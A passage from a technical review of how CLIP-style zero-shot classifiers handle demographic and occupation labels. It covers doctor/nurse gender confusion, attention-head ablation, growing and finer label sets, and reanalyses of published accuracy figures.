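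*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a zero-shot test from October 2026 in which CLIP classified 95.3% of faces correctly into four race groups and 99.9% correctly by gender. FairFace's trained classifier scored 95.7% and 99.7% on the same faces. For four broad race groups, a zero-shot classifier using only label texts can be nearly as accurate as one trained on labelled photographs.

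That test used faces from image generators and took the correct labels from the prompts, such as "a group of three Black women". Generated faces may be more typical of each group than real ones. The test also left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces, because earlier research had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups. Its results are therefore weak evidence about classifying photographs of real people with all seven FairFace labels.

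### When the image vectors may lack the information

A study of student engagement found something closer to a failure on the image side. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested whether CLIP could rate how engaged students looked in webcam pictures, on four levels from "not engaged at all" to "highly engaged". With the best of three sets of prompts, CLIP got 37.0% of 300 pictures right, compared with 35.3% for always choosing the most common level.

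To find the cause, Goyal and colleagues plotted the image vectors in two dimensions. The images clustered by student, and each cluster mixed all four levels of engagement. They also found that one or two labels scored highest for most images, whatever the true level, and that all image-label similarities lay within a range of about 0.07. They conclude that CLIP has no usable signal for how engaged an individual student is.

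That goes further than the evidence, because a map of this kind displays the largest differences between vectors, and a direction that separates the levels could be too small to appear on it. Images that overlap may still be easy to sort with label texts, as with Herzog and Wang's dogs and cats. When the same label scores highest for nearly every picture, an offset may be the reason. Goyal and colleagues didn't refit the thresholds or train a linear probe, though they recommend the probe for future work.

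CLIP's scores are normally close together, so the narrow range of similarities isn't a warning sign in itself. The range also doesn't measure the distance between the label texts, although Goyal and colleagues take it as a sign that CLIP treats the four levels as near-synonyms.

Other evidence still makes an image-side failure likely. Models trained for this task reach only 55–65% on the same collection, often using whole video clips instead of single frames. Engagement is also partly a state of mind, which a single frame may not show.

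The same CLIP model did far better on 1,168 pictures of whole classrooms, where the correct engagement level depended on visible behaviour such as reading or raising a hand. Accuracy was 14.4% with labels that ran from "not engaged at all" to "highly engaged", but 67.3% with labels such as "a classroom with attentive, interested students showing focused posture". The image vectors were identical in both tests, so the first set of labels caused the low accuracy.

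### Categories that people disagree about

A classifier can confuse some race categories even when it uses no label texts. To label the race of people in LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues fine-tuned a SigLIP model with a new classification layer in place of label vectors. It reached about 87% accuracy across seven groups and an "unclear" category. Its F1 score, which combines precision (how often an assigned label is correct) and recall, was 0.87 for East Asian and 0.84 for Southeast Asian, mainly because it confused the two. A near collision between label texts can't explain that confusion.

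These scores come from fairly easy images. Girrbach and colleagues kept a picture only if three other models agreed on the person's race and a keyword in the caption indicated the same race. This filter kept 33.5% of the candidates for the Black category but only 2.7% for the Latino category. The classifier's F1 score for Latino faces was 0.91, one of the highest, probably because the filter had removed nearly everyone who was hard to classify.

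They also asked two people to label 648 of the pictures. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.654, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If all eight categories were equally common, the two would have given the same answer for about 70% of the pictures. The average agreement between a person and the classifier was nearly as high, at 0.638. The two people often disagreed about whether a face was East Asian or Southeast Asian, and about whether it was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Girrbach and colleagues note that other studies found even lower agreement, because those studies didn't use a classifier's predictions to select the pictures.

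*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports similar confusion among people who gave their first impression of a face. They labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and Latino faces as Middle Eastern about as often as Latino. They had far less trouble with Asian, Black and White faces.

Models that write their answers instead of comparing label vectors also confuse the same pairs. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), two such models labelled 73–84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. CLIP's low accuracy on the seven race labels in D3G may therefore be due as much to the categories as to the label vectors.

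Merging groups shows how the choice of categories affects accuracy. On photographs from outside FairFace, the classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained recognised 76.4% of East Asian and 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces. When they counted the two as a single Asian group, it recognised 88.3%. The image vectors were good enough to identify the broad group, and most of the errors came from dividing it in two.

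When annotators disagree this much, accuracy measures agreement with a particular set of annotators. FairFace also leaves out the faces on which its annotators couldn't agree, so a test on the rest misses many of the faces that would be hardest to classify. Testers could keep those faces and report how often annotators disagreed about each pair of groups. If a classifier confuses East Asian and Southeast Asian faces about as often as people do, new prompts are unlikely to help.

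### Labels for non-binary people

None of the collections behind the gender results above has a non-binary category. FairFace and Adience have two genders. Girrbach and colleagues use "female", "male", "mixed" for pictures that show people of both genders, and "unclear" for pictures with no visible cues. They state that their labels don't cover non-binary people. Because these collections have no test images for a non-binary label, its recall can't be calculated from them.

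CLIP will still compute a vector for "a photo of a non-binary person" and give that label to any picture whose highest score is for that label. A user can measure how close the vector is to those for "man", "woman" and "person", but this doesn't show whether CLIP applies the label to the right people.

A photograph doesn't reveal how someone identifies, so more annotation by strangers wouldn't solve this. The people in the pictures would have to supply the labels themselves, as they did for race in the photographs that Wolfe and colleagues used. Even then, a linear probe might fail because non-binary people don't have a common appearance, and in that case no wording of the label could work.

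## Occupation labels and the confusion of doctors with nurses

CLIP-style models often label female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Pictures of the two jobs can look very similar, with the same scrubs and hospital rooms, so training can lead a model to use gender to tell them apart.

### The gender part of a label difference

The classifier prefers "doctor" to "nurse" if the image vector v has a positive inner product with d = t_doctor − t_nurse. Let g be a vector of length 1 that points from "woman" towards "man" in the text space. The difference d then splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

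d = a g + o, where a = d·g.

The gender part is a g. The remainder, o, is the occupational part, which holds whatever else separates the two labels, including accidents of wording. An image's score difference splits in the same way:

v·d = a (v·g) + v·o.

If a is positive, a picture scores higher on "doctor" the further its vector lies towards "man", whatever the person's job.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the occupational part adds 0.004 for a doctor and subtracts 0.004 for a nurse, while the gender part adds 0.006 for a man and subtracts 0.006 for a woman. Male doctors score +0.010 and female nurses −0.010, so both get the right label. Female doctors score −0.002 and male nurses +0.002, so both get the wrong label. In a collection where 80% of the doctors are men and 80% of the nurses are women, this classifier would still be right 80% of the time.

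Gender can make a model confuse two occupations when the difference between their label vectors has a small occupational part and a larger gender part. Closeness alone doesn't cause the confusion. This combination is more likely for jobs that look alike in photographs. For "doctor" and "pilot", the occupational part is probably large enough that gender rarely changes the answer.

### How to test a pair of labels

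A tester first needs the direction g. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found one for word vectors, which are learned from text alone, by subtracting one vector from the other in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and computing the main direction the differences share. A tester can do the same in CLIP with prompts such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man".

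The cosine between d and g then gives the gender part's share of the difference, but it doesn't measure how many predictions the gender part changes, because image vectors may vary much more along g than along o.

For that, the tester needs photographs of male and female doctors and nurses. The tester classifies them once with d and once with o alone, refitting the threshold each time because removing the gender part also changes the offset. If the gap in recall between male and female doctors shrinks with o, the gender part of the labels was causing it.

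A gap that remains is harder to interpret. The image encoder may place women's pictures closer to "nurse" along o itself, or the men in the photographs may wear white coats more often. The direction g may also have missed some of the gender information. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) found such leftover information in word vectors. After an earlier method had removed the gender direction, the 1,000 most gender-biased words still split into two clusters that matched their original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal.

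The tester should also remove only the difference between the text vectors for "man" and "woman". *SANER* (2024) describes a common projection that removes every component along either vector, including what the two have in common.

### What the occupation cosines show

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) compared CLIP's text vectors for twelve occupations with the vectors for the "male" and "female" versions of each occupation. The table gives half of the results.

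| Occupation | Cosine with male version | Cosine with female version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.052 |
| doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.011 |
| receptionist | 0.954 | 0.962 | −0.008 |
| nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

"Nurse" is closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", but nine of the twelve occupations, including "doctor" and "firefighter", are closer to their male versions. Averaged over all twelve, the male version is closer by 0.018.

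These cosines compare each occupation only with gendered versions of itself, so they don't measure how far apart two occupations are. "Doctor" and "teacher" have the same two values, but their vectors could still be far apart. Kuchlous and colleagues don't report the cosine between "doctor" and "nurse".

Kuchlous and colleagues also give each occupation's cosine with the average of its two gendered versions, which allows a rough estimate of the gender part of d. It follows that "male nurse" and "female nurse" are about 0.31 apart, and "male doctor" and "female doctor" about 0.29. If the step from female to male were the same vector for both jobs, the gender part of d would be about (0.015 + 0.022)/0.30, or 0.12, long.

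How much that matters depends on the distance between the "doctor" and "nurse" vectors, which is unknown. The gender part would be about a quarter as long as d if their cosine were 0.9, and about three fifths as long if it were 0.98. The estimate is fragile because "male nurse" is a set phrase in English and "male doctor" is not, so the two steps probably differ.

In the same study, Kuchlous and colleagues also collected pictures of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored all of them on both job titles. Pictures of men averaged 0.800 on "doctor" and 0.772 on "nurse", while pictures of women averaged 0.780 and 0.833. These scores are far above CLIP's usual image-text cosines of about 0.25, so they are presumably on another scale. As the split predicts, the men scored higher on "doctor" and the women on "nurse", although both groups included both jobs.

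### Doctors and nurses in FACET

The best evidence on actual errors comes from *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a collection of about 32,000 photographs showing some 50,000 people. Trained annotators gave each person one of 52 labels, mostly jobs, sports and pastimes, and recorded how they perceived the person's gender. The job labels are also perceptions, since the annotators saw only the pictures. Because a person in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, annotators could add a second label, and the researchers counted either as correct.

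In a test of ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, recall for nurses was 12.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. "Doctor" wasn't among the ten classes that most favoured men, and the tenth of those had a gap of 1.4 points, so any advantage for men on "doctor" was no larger than that.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, which tested a larger model, ViT-L/14, trained on the public LAION-2B collection. They left out ten FACET classes, such as "patient" and "student", to which the model wrongly assigned many images. The model was 64.3% accurate on the remaining 42 classes (25,416 images), and its predictions differed significantly between men and women in 19 of those classes.

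| People in the image | Labelled doctor | Labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Female doctors | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Male nurses | 20.1% | 44.9% |
| Female nurses | 3.1% | 83.1% |

The model labelled male nurses as "doctor" more often than it gave female doctors that label. It also gave male doctors the label "nurse" slightly more often than "doctor", which suggests an offset towards "nurse" on top of the gender effect.

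We can roughly compare the effects of gender and job using only the images that the model labelled "doctor" or "nurse", if we assume that the differences between the "doctor" and "nurse" scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group. By this estimate, the averages for men and women in the same job were 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations apart, while those for doctors and nurses of the same gender were 0.5 to 0.75 apart. Gender, along with anything else that differed between pictures of men and women, therefore affected the choice about twice as much as job did.

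Age also seems to affect whether the model labels a nurse as a doctor. It labelled 28.6% of older nurses as doctors, but only 4.3% of young ones. But FACET contains few older nurses, and a larger share of them may be men.

Several things could explain why the gaps are so much larger than in 2023. The two tests used different models and training data. Yasser and colleagues appear to accept only one correct label per image, so if annotators had labelled a woman in scrubs both "doctor" and "nurse", one of those answers could count as an error. Their images probably also include group photographs, since Gustafson and colleagues found only about 21,000 with a single annotated person. "Nurse" could be a reasonable answer for a photograph of a doctor standing next to a nurse.

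#### Overlapping synonyms

The label texts may also have made the jobs harder to tell apart. Yasser and colleagues wrote five texts for each occupation and averaged their vectors. The doctor texts include "medical professional" and "healthcare provider", which also describe nurses, and the nurse texts include "healthcare worker", which also describes doctors. Including these overlapping texts in the averages would probably shorten the occupational part of d. The nurse texts also include "caregiver", which may add to the gender part.

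It isn't clear whether the classifier used these averages. The study used them to look for biased parts of the image encoder and describe what those parts respond to. It says only that the classifier was derived from TextSpan, an existing method for describing parts of CLIP in words, and doesn't list the label texts. The 78.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about the plain labels "doctor" and "nurse" until someone repeats the test with those two words.

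### Removing four attention heads

Yasser and colleagues also looked for the source of the gender effect inside the image encoder, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. A head is a small unit that gathers information from different parts of the picture. Before it is scaled to length 1, the image vector is a sum of contributions from these 384 heads and the encoder's other components, so researchers can measure how much each head adds to the score for any label.

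They looked for heads whose output was much more similar to the text vector for one gender than to the vectors for the others, and chose four in the last three layers. They then replaced the contribution of each of these four heads with its average over all images, so that the head still adds a constant to every image vector but no longer distinguishes one image from another.

They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 if men and women in the same job receive the same mix of predicted labels and 1 if the predicted label is as strongly tied to gender as possible. Average V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.42 percentage points to 64.72%. When they instead removed four random heads from the same layers, repeating this ten times, V stayed at 0.381 on average and accuracy fell slightly.

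The effect on doctors was much larger. The share of female doctors labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6% (from 24 to 53 of 179), while the share of male doctors rose only from 37.2% to 38.3%. A single head in the last layer accounted for most of the change. Removing the four heads also improved accuracy for women in craft jobs, whom the model had often labelled as sellers. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, probably because the model had been using gender to recognise female nurses.

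The label vectors stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from changing the image vectors. This is evidence that part of the fault lies in the image encoder, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the label texts. The gender term in the score is a (v·g), and making v·g equal for all images removes its effect, as setting a to zero would. A head that encodes gender accurately does harm here only because the label vectors have a gender component, whereas a head that moves women's pictures towards "nurse" along o would do harm even without one. Removing a head can't distinguish these cases. Classifying with o alone and leaving the encoder intact could, but Yasser and colleagues didn't run that test.

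The researchers also chose the heads using the same images and measure they used to report the improvement. They tried 2,400 combinations of two selection thresholds and kept the one with the lowest V among those that didn't reduce accuracy, an advantage the random heads didn't have. Selection is still unlikely to explain the fall in V, which is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random trials. The accuracy gain is less certain because it is only about two standard deviations above the random average.

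In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by selecting attention heads using pictures of 25 occupations and testing the result on 152 others. An image generator produced pictures of both men and women for every occupation, which makes it easier to compare the genders within a job, although generated pictures may exaggerate stereotypes.

The image encoder may matter less in models that generate text answers. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied one such model, LLaVA-1.5, and traced its gender bias on FACET mainly to the layers that process language.

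### Ten occupations that are easy to tell apart

CLIP does far better on IdenProf, a collection of pictures of chefs, doctors, engineers, farmers, firefighters, judges, mechanics, pilots, police officers and waiters. Hickmon reports an accuracy of 95.14% for the ViT-L/14 model with plain job titles, and between 94.73% and 96.52% across five kinds of prompt. With D3G's generated pictures, which changed overall accuracy by less than half a point, recall for doctors was 98.8%, compared with about 25% for men and women together in the FACET test.

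Much of this contrast probably comes from the label set. IdenProf has no "nurse" label that a doctor in scrubs could be mistaken for, and most of the other jobs come with distinctive clothes or surroundings. The pictures may also be easier to classify, because the test probably kept only those in which the FairFace classifier could find a face. Hickmon gives the size of the test set as 2,000, but an accuracy of 95.14% is impossible with 2,000 images. The published percentages fit a total of 1,234, including only 51 firefighters.

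The high accuracy is also weak evidence of accuracy on women, who make up 19.4% of the people in IdenProf. If women made up the same share of the test pictures and every error were on a picture of a woman, recall for women would be about 75%. Hickmon doesn't report results by gender.

A tester could add "nurse" to the ten labels and run the same pictures again. If the model then labeled a doctor "nurse", that would be an error the current labels cannot reveal. Counting those errors separately for men and women would show whether the gender gap in FACET also appears in clear pictures of one person.

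## What happens as labels become finer and more numerous

Hickmon expects broad demographic labels to be safe and finer ones to be harder to distinguish. This is difficult to test because lengthening a label list usually changes several things at once. If a user adds a label for something the list didn't cover, such as "pilot" beside "doctor" and "nurse", the classifier may assign it images that previously went to the old labels. Dividing "Asian" into "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian" requires the classifier to separate pictures that look more alike. If "person" is added beside "woman", a picture of a woman has two correct labels.

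### Room in the embedding space

It might seem that label vectors must crowd together as their number grows. But if n vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine c with one another, the squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so

c ≥ −1/(n − 1).

The vectors reach this limit when they form a regular simplex, the equivalent of an equilateral triangle in more dimensions. A simplex of n vectors needs n − 1 dimensions, and CLIP's ViT-L/14 model has 768. Seven race labels could therefore all have a cosine of −0.17 with one another, which puts them 1.53 apart. FairFace's seven races, two genders and nine age bands make 126 combinations, and labels for all of them could have a cosine of −0.008 with one another, which puts them 1.42 apart. Going from 7 labels to 126 reduces the possible distance between them by only about 7%.

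A 768-dimensional embedding space has room for even 2,000 well-separated labels. If their directions were random, their cosines would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, and the highest among the two million pairs would be only about 0.18. Training places real CLIP labels much closer together, with typical cosines around 0.75.

Results from Char and colleagues also suggest that the number of dimensions isn't the bottleneck. All 30 encoder combinations they trained produced 512-dimensional vectors, yet zero-shot accuracy changed with encoder size and weight decay strength. Uesaka and colleagues describe a limit on dimensions, but it concerns all images and texts at once, not a single label set. If finer labels do worse, overlapping images and scarce captions are more likely causes.

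### More labels for the same images

Ren and colleagues measured how classification changes as a label set grows. They started with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, such as insects or flowers. They first classified each group's images using only that group's five labels, then added the other groups' labels one group at a time, in random order.

The "stability" measure keeps the images fixed and adds only labels, so every added label is wrong for every image. The "extensibility" measure also adds the new groups' images. Both are averages over every step of the expansion, so they understate the loss at the end. The table also includes two label sets built from ImageNet.

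| Label set and model | Accuracy with own group's labels | Stability | Extensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups of 5 (ResNet-101) | 68.3% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups of 5 (ViT-B/32) | 78.0% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, 13 groups of 20 (ViT-B/32) | 80.8% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet, 17 groups of 4 (ViT-B/32) | 78.0% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

Stability and extensibility are nearly equal by construction, so extensibility adds little separate evidence. When all groups have the same size, both tests compare an image with the same number of extra labels, and the only difference is that extensibility includes the starting point in its average.

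An added wrong label can turn a correct prediction into an error but never the reverse, so some loss is expected. For insects it was large. ViT-B/32 classified 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly with five labels and 57.0% after Ren and colleagues had added the other 95. Guessing also becomes harder as labels are added, and a simple correction for this is

(accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n),

which is 0 for random guessing among n labels and 1 for perfect accuracy. The corrected figure for insects still falls, from 0.77 to 0.57.

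However, the number of labels is a poor predictor of the loss. The average loss over the whole expansion was 0.53 percentage points for flowers and 21.08 for medium-sized mammals. The first ImageNet set grew to 260 labels but lost less than CIFAR-100 did with 100.

Ren and colleagues also searched a large dictionary for the three extra labels that would lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 the most. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered it by 52.7 points. Two of these labels are correct for the images the model assigns to them, since every image in the set is a bitmap and Equidae is the family that includes horses, one of the ten classes.

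Ren and colleagues attribute the losses to confusion among competing text vectors. The stability test shows that extra labels cause the errors, but not that those labels' vectors are too close to the correct label's vector. A blurry picture of a beetle could resemble something in another group even if the two labels' vectors were far apart.

#### Names of celebrities

Adding people's names to a set of labels makes the set larger without making the labels finer, since each name refers to a different person. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested whether CLIP could name celebrities in photographs. The ViT-L/14 model chose the right name for 59.2% of the pictures with 100 candidate names, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000.

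The tenfold increase lowered accuracy by 15.9 points. Doubling the list after that lowered it by only 1.1 points, compared with the nearly five expected at the earlier rate per doubling, and the three other models tested lost about as little. The second thousand names may have belonged to less famous people, whose names seldom appeared in captions and so seldom scored highest. Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether the photographs changed along with the names, so harder pictures may also explain part of the first drop.

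#### Long lists and low probabilities

A longer list of labels also lowers the average probability per label. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP 300 occupations as labels for photographs of members of the US Congress, which makes the average only 0.33%. They looked at every label above a threshold, not just the top one.

At a threshold of 4%, the leading labels were "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman", near-synonyms that split the probability between them. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% added "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A label at 0.5% can still match the image almost as well as the top label, since at CLIP's scale of 100 its cosine is only 0.037 lower than that of a label at 20%. Anyone who shows users several labels per picture may therefore display stereotypes that a test of the top label would miss.

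#### When an extra label helps

Adding a label can reduce errors if it supplies a correct answer that was missing, as "child" did in OpenAI's FairFace test. *Evaluating CLIP* reports that, with the added label, the share of people who received a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7% at ages 10–19, but only from 13.9% to 13.4% at ages 30–39 and from 10.4% to 9.4% above 70.

Adding the label "child" changed little for adults. It was another wrong label for them, and the model could still assign them the crime-related and non-human labels.

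### "Person" beside "woman"

"Person" and "woman" both describe a picture of a woman, but the classifier has to choose one. If caption writers use each label whenever it applies, the ideal score from training is higher for the more specific label. When a label fits a share a of all images and is equally likely to accompany any image it fits, its ideal score on those images is ln(1/a) plus a constant. If "person" fits 20% of images and "woman" fits 10%, their scores on a picture of a woman would be 1.6 and 2.3 before adding the constant, so the classifier would choose "woman".

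Caption writers often leave out a person's group, and then the general label can score higher than the labels that name a group. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, measured how often the general label scores higher. They used ViT-B/32 on 86,744 FairFace images to compare "a photo of a person" with the seven race labels, then separately with the two gender labels and the nine age labels. To keep large groups from dominating, they repeatedly drew equal-sized samples from each group.

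"Person" scored higher than every race label for 47.9% of White faces, but for less than 17% of the faces in each other group and less than 1.5% of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces. It scored higher than the gender labels for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Age made the largest difference. "Person" scored higher than all nine age labels for 57.9% of people aged 30–39, 6.7% of those over 70 and less than 1% of children under ten.

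The gaps were wider for some combinations of race, gender and age. Among people over 70, "person" scored higher than the race labels for 70.7% of White men but only 13.7% of Black women.

These answers are all correct, since everyone in the pictures is a person. But with "person" in the label set, recall for "White" could not exceed 52.1% on these images, however well the model separated White faces from the others. An auditor who used such a set to count groups would also undercount White people and people in their thirties. This fits the earlier evidence that captions rarely mention when someone is white, and that CLIP's scores for "White" and "person" rise and fall together.

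### Finer labels for the same images

Comparing accuracy at two levels of detail is misleading because finer distinctions are harder for any classifier. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by scoring general labels in two ways on the same images. They added 820 broader labels to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that a picture of a leopard also counted as a big cat, a feline, a mammal and an animal. For "feline", one method used the score for the text "feline" itself, and the other used the highest score among the finest labels below it, such as "leopard" and "lion".

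For each label, the evaluation ranked all the images by score and used mean average precision (mAP), which has a maximum of 100, to measure how consistently the correct images ranked above the others.

| Model | Finest labels | General labels, own text | General labels, highest score among the finest labels below |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.10 | 24.91 | 58.73 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.06 | 33.64 | 72.25 |
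| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 68.28 | 32.70 | 74.93 |
| UniCL, trained on ImageNet-21K | 26.28 | 38.15 | 41.23 |

Pooling CLIP's results for specific labels such as "leopard" and "lion" identifies felines better than using the label "feline". Pooling the finest labels improved the result for 775 of the 820 general labels. A larger model and more training data didn't close the gap. It nearly disappeared in a version of UniCL, a CLIP-like model that also learns from category labels, whose training data included many general categories by name.

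Accuracy generally rose as labels became more specific, then dipped at the most specific level. Xu and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-2B for the class names and found that more specific names were also more frequent, except at the most specific level. The best labels were therefore moderately specific ones that appear often in captions.

This partly conflicts with Hickmon's expectation, because broad labels can perform poorly. By analogy, "nurse" might work better than either "health worker" or the title of a nursing speciality. That is only an inference, since ImageNet consists mostly of animals and objects. The test also ranked images for one label at a time, whereas a classifier compares labels for one image.

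#### Separating the text from the images

Some of the loss with finer labels remains even when a classifier learns from labelled images. *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026) compared SAM 3, which finds objects that match a text prompt but isn't a CLIP-style classifier, with SnapHead, a small classifier trained on twenty labelled images of each of the finest classes. Both classified the same objects at every level of detail. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

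| Objects and labels | SAM 3, text labels | SnapHead, labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, by body type | 0.481 | 0.608 |
| Cars, by model | 0.063 | 0.269 |
| Ships, ship or dock | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Ships, by category | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Ships, by hull type | 0.152 | 0.245 |

SnapHead's scores on cars fell steeply too, so text labels can't be the whole explanation. Telling one car model from another is hard, and twenty examples may not be enough. On aircraft, however, SnapHead's score fell only from 0.582 for the manufacturer to 0.425 for the exact variant, while SAM 3 never scored above 0.045. The pictures evidently contained useful information that SAM 3 failed to use when given text labels, even at the broadest level.

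Another way to find the source of the errors is to score the same predictions at two levels of detail. *AspectCLIP* (2026) defines fine-grained accuracy as the share of images that receive exactly the right label, and coarse-grained accuracy as the share whose label belongs to the right broad group. If a classifier labels a Southeast Asian face East Asian, it makes a fine-grained error but not a coarse one. Coarse accuracy is higher partly by chance, because a random guess among seven race labels picks one of the two Asian labels 29% of the time, but picks a particular one of them only 14% of the time.

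#### How much finer groups overlap

Wolfe and Caliskan took measurements that give an idea of how much the images of demographic groups overlap. They computed each group's self-similarity, the average cosine between two different images from the group. Subtracting self-similarity from 1 gives the spread of the group's image vectors, measured as their average squared distance from the group's mean.

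White faces had a self-similarity of 0.573, and therefore a spread of 0.427. The spread for White men aged 50–59 was 0.407, so specifying gender and a ten-year age band reduced it by only about 5%. Nearly all the differences between these pictures came from something other than gender and age. Black faces had a spread of 0.396, but for Black boys aged 0–2 it was 0.233, or 41% less. A narrow label can therefore describe a visually distinctive group, such as babies.

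When the spread is large, the differences the classifier needs are small compared with the other differences between the pictures, so an inaccurate difference direction can easily pick up something irrelevant. The two groups may still be separable.

### Four and seven race groups in D3G

Hickmon describes two versions of the race labels, one with seven groups and one with four (White, Black, Indian and Asian), but the paper reports accuracy only for the seven groups. Hickmon's earlier thesis on D3G, *Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification* (2024), does the same, so neither allows a direct comparison of broad and fine labels on the same pictures.

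Plain CLIP classified 28.20% of the IdenProf pictures correctly with texts such as "a photo of a black person", and 44.65% with texts that also named a profession, such as "a photo of a black doctor". Random guessing among seven labels would get 14.3% right. Corrected for chance, the two scores are 0.16 and 0.35, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

The correct answers in this test came from the FairFace classifier, and they don't match the dataset author's statement, which Hickmon repeats, that 91.1% of the people are White. With D3G's generated pictures and the simpler texts, recall was 8.92% for White people and at most 66.42% for any other group. If 91.1% of the people had been White, overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 14%, yet Hickmon reports 31.85%.

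The test's group sizes can be inferred from the published percentages. The counts in the table reproduce every recall and the overall accuracy, and they add up to 1,234 images, the same total as in the occupation results. The recalls are for D3G, because Hickmon doesn't report them for plain CLIP.

| Group, according to the FairFace classifier | Images | Recall, race only in the text | Recall, race and profession in the text |
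|---|---|---|---|
| White | 415 | 8.9% | 68.2% |
| Middle Eastern | 355 | 32.7% | 13.8% |
| East Asian | 237 | 52.7% | 43.5% |
| Black | 134 | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 34 | 8.8% | 20.6% |
| Indian | 33 | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Latino | 26 | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| All | 1,234 | 31.9% | 45.4% |

The classifier labelled only 34% of the people White and 29% Middle Eastern. It probably labelled many people Middle Eastern whom the dataset's author saw as White, though that can't account for the whole difference. Labelling everyone "White" would have been more accurate than plain CLIP, at 33.6% against 28.20%.

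Naming a profession raised recall for White people by 59 points, while the average recall of the other six groups fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.0%. Hickmon suggests that professions help because they are common in CLIP's training data, but the change looks mostly like a shift in the offset towards "White". One possible reason is that chefs and doctors often wear white, so "a white doctor" fits their clothes as well as their perceived race.

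The closest result for four groups comes from *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, where CLIP reached 95.3% accuracy, or 0.94 after correcting for chance. The number of labels alone can't explain the gap between 0.94 and 0.16, because the four-label test used generated faces and left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories. FairFace's classifier, which has all seven labels, occasionally assigned a face to one of those two groups.

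A fair comparison would use the same photographs for both label sets. It would also merge the seven-label predictions into the four broad groups, to show how many errors put a photograph in the wrong group.

### Single years of age

Age is a natural test of very fine labels because a user can divide it into bands of any width, down to single years. Accuracy depends heavily on that width. The earlier example used unbiased age estimates with a standard deviation of five years, and the table extends it to other widths. It assumes normally distributed errors and ages spread evenly between 0 and 80, and it ignores the small effect of the two ends of the scale.

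| Width of each band | Number of labels | Accuracy | Accuracy corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4 | 80% | 0.73 |
| 10 years | 8 | 61% | 0.55 |
| 5 years | 16 | 37% | 0.33 |
| 1 year | 80 | 8% | 0.07 |

The estimates are the same in every row, with an average error of four years. Accuracy still falls from 80% to 8%, and correcting for chance hardly helps, because the correction treats an error of one year like an error of forty. For ordered labels, the average error in years is a better measure.

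The vectors for "a 34-year-old" and "a 35-year-old" can nearly collide without causing a problem, since people of those ages look alike. But scores need to change steadily along the age scale, so that a user can average the ages, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. If all the probabilities are nearly equal, every estimate moves towards the middle of the scale, and children and old people get the largest errors.

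The success of "person" against the age bands suggests that CLIP may not learn such a scale from captions. If captions contain little information about whether someone is in their thirties or forties, they probably contain even less about exact age in years. Methods for ordered labels, such as OrdinalCLIP and NumCLIP, therefore train on photographs with known ages.

### Distances along a demographic hierarchy

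Neither D3G nor the thesis tests whether finer demographic labels are closer together. Wolfe and Caliskan measured similarities between images and between images and labels, but not between labels. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, not distance, along a hierarchy of ImageNet classes rather than demographic groups.

A tester could easily measure this by following a path such as "Asian", "Southeast Asian" and "Vietnamese", and at each level dividing the distance between neighbouring labels by the distance between rewordings of one label. If the expectation is right, this ratio should fall towards 1 or below as the labels become finer. Labels of similar length and grammar would make the comparison fairer.

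## Repairs, and what each can restore

If a classifier confuses two labels, a user can change the label texts, the thresholds, the label vectors, or the model. The right choice depends on the fault. The table lists the faults that each repair can fix if it works as intended.

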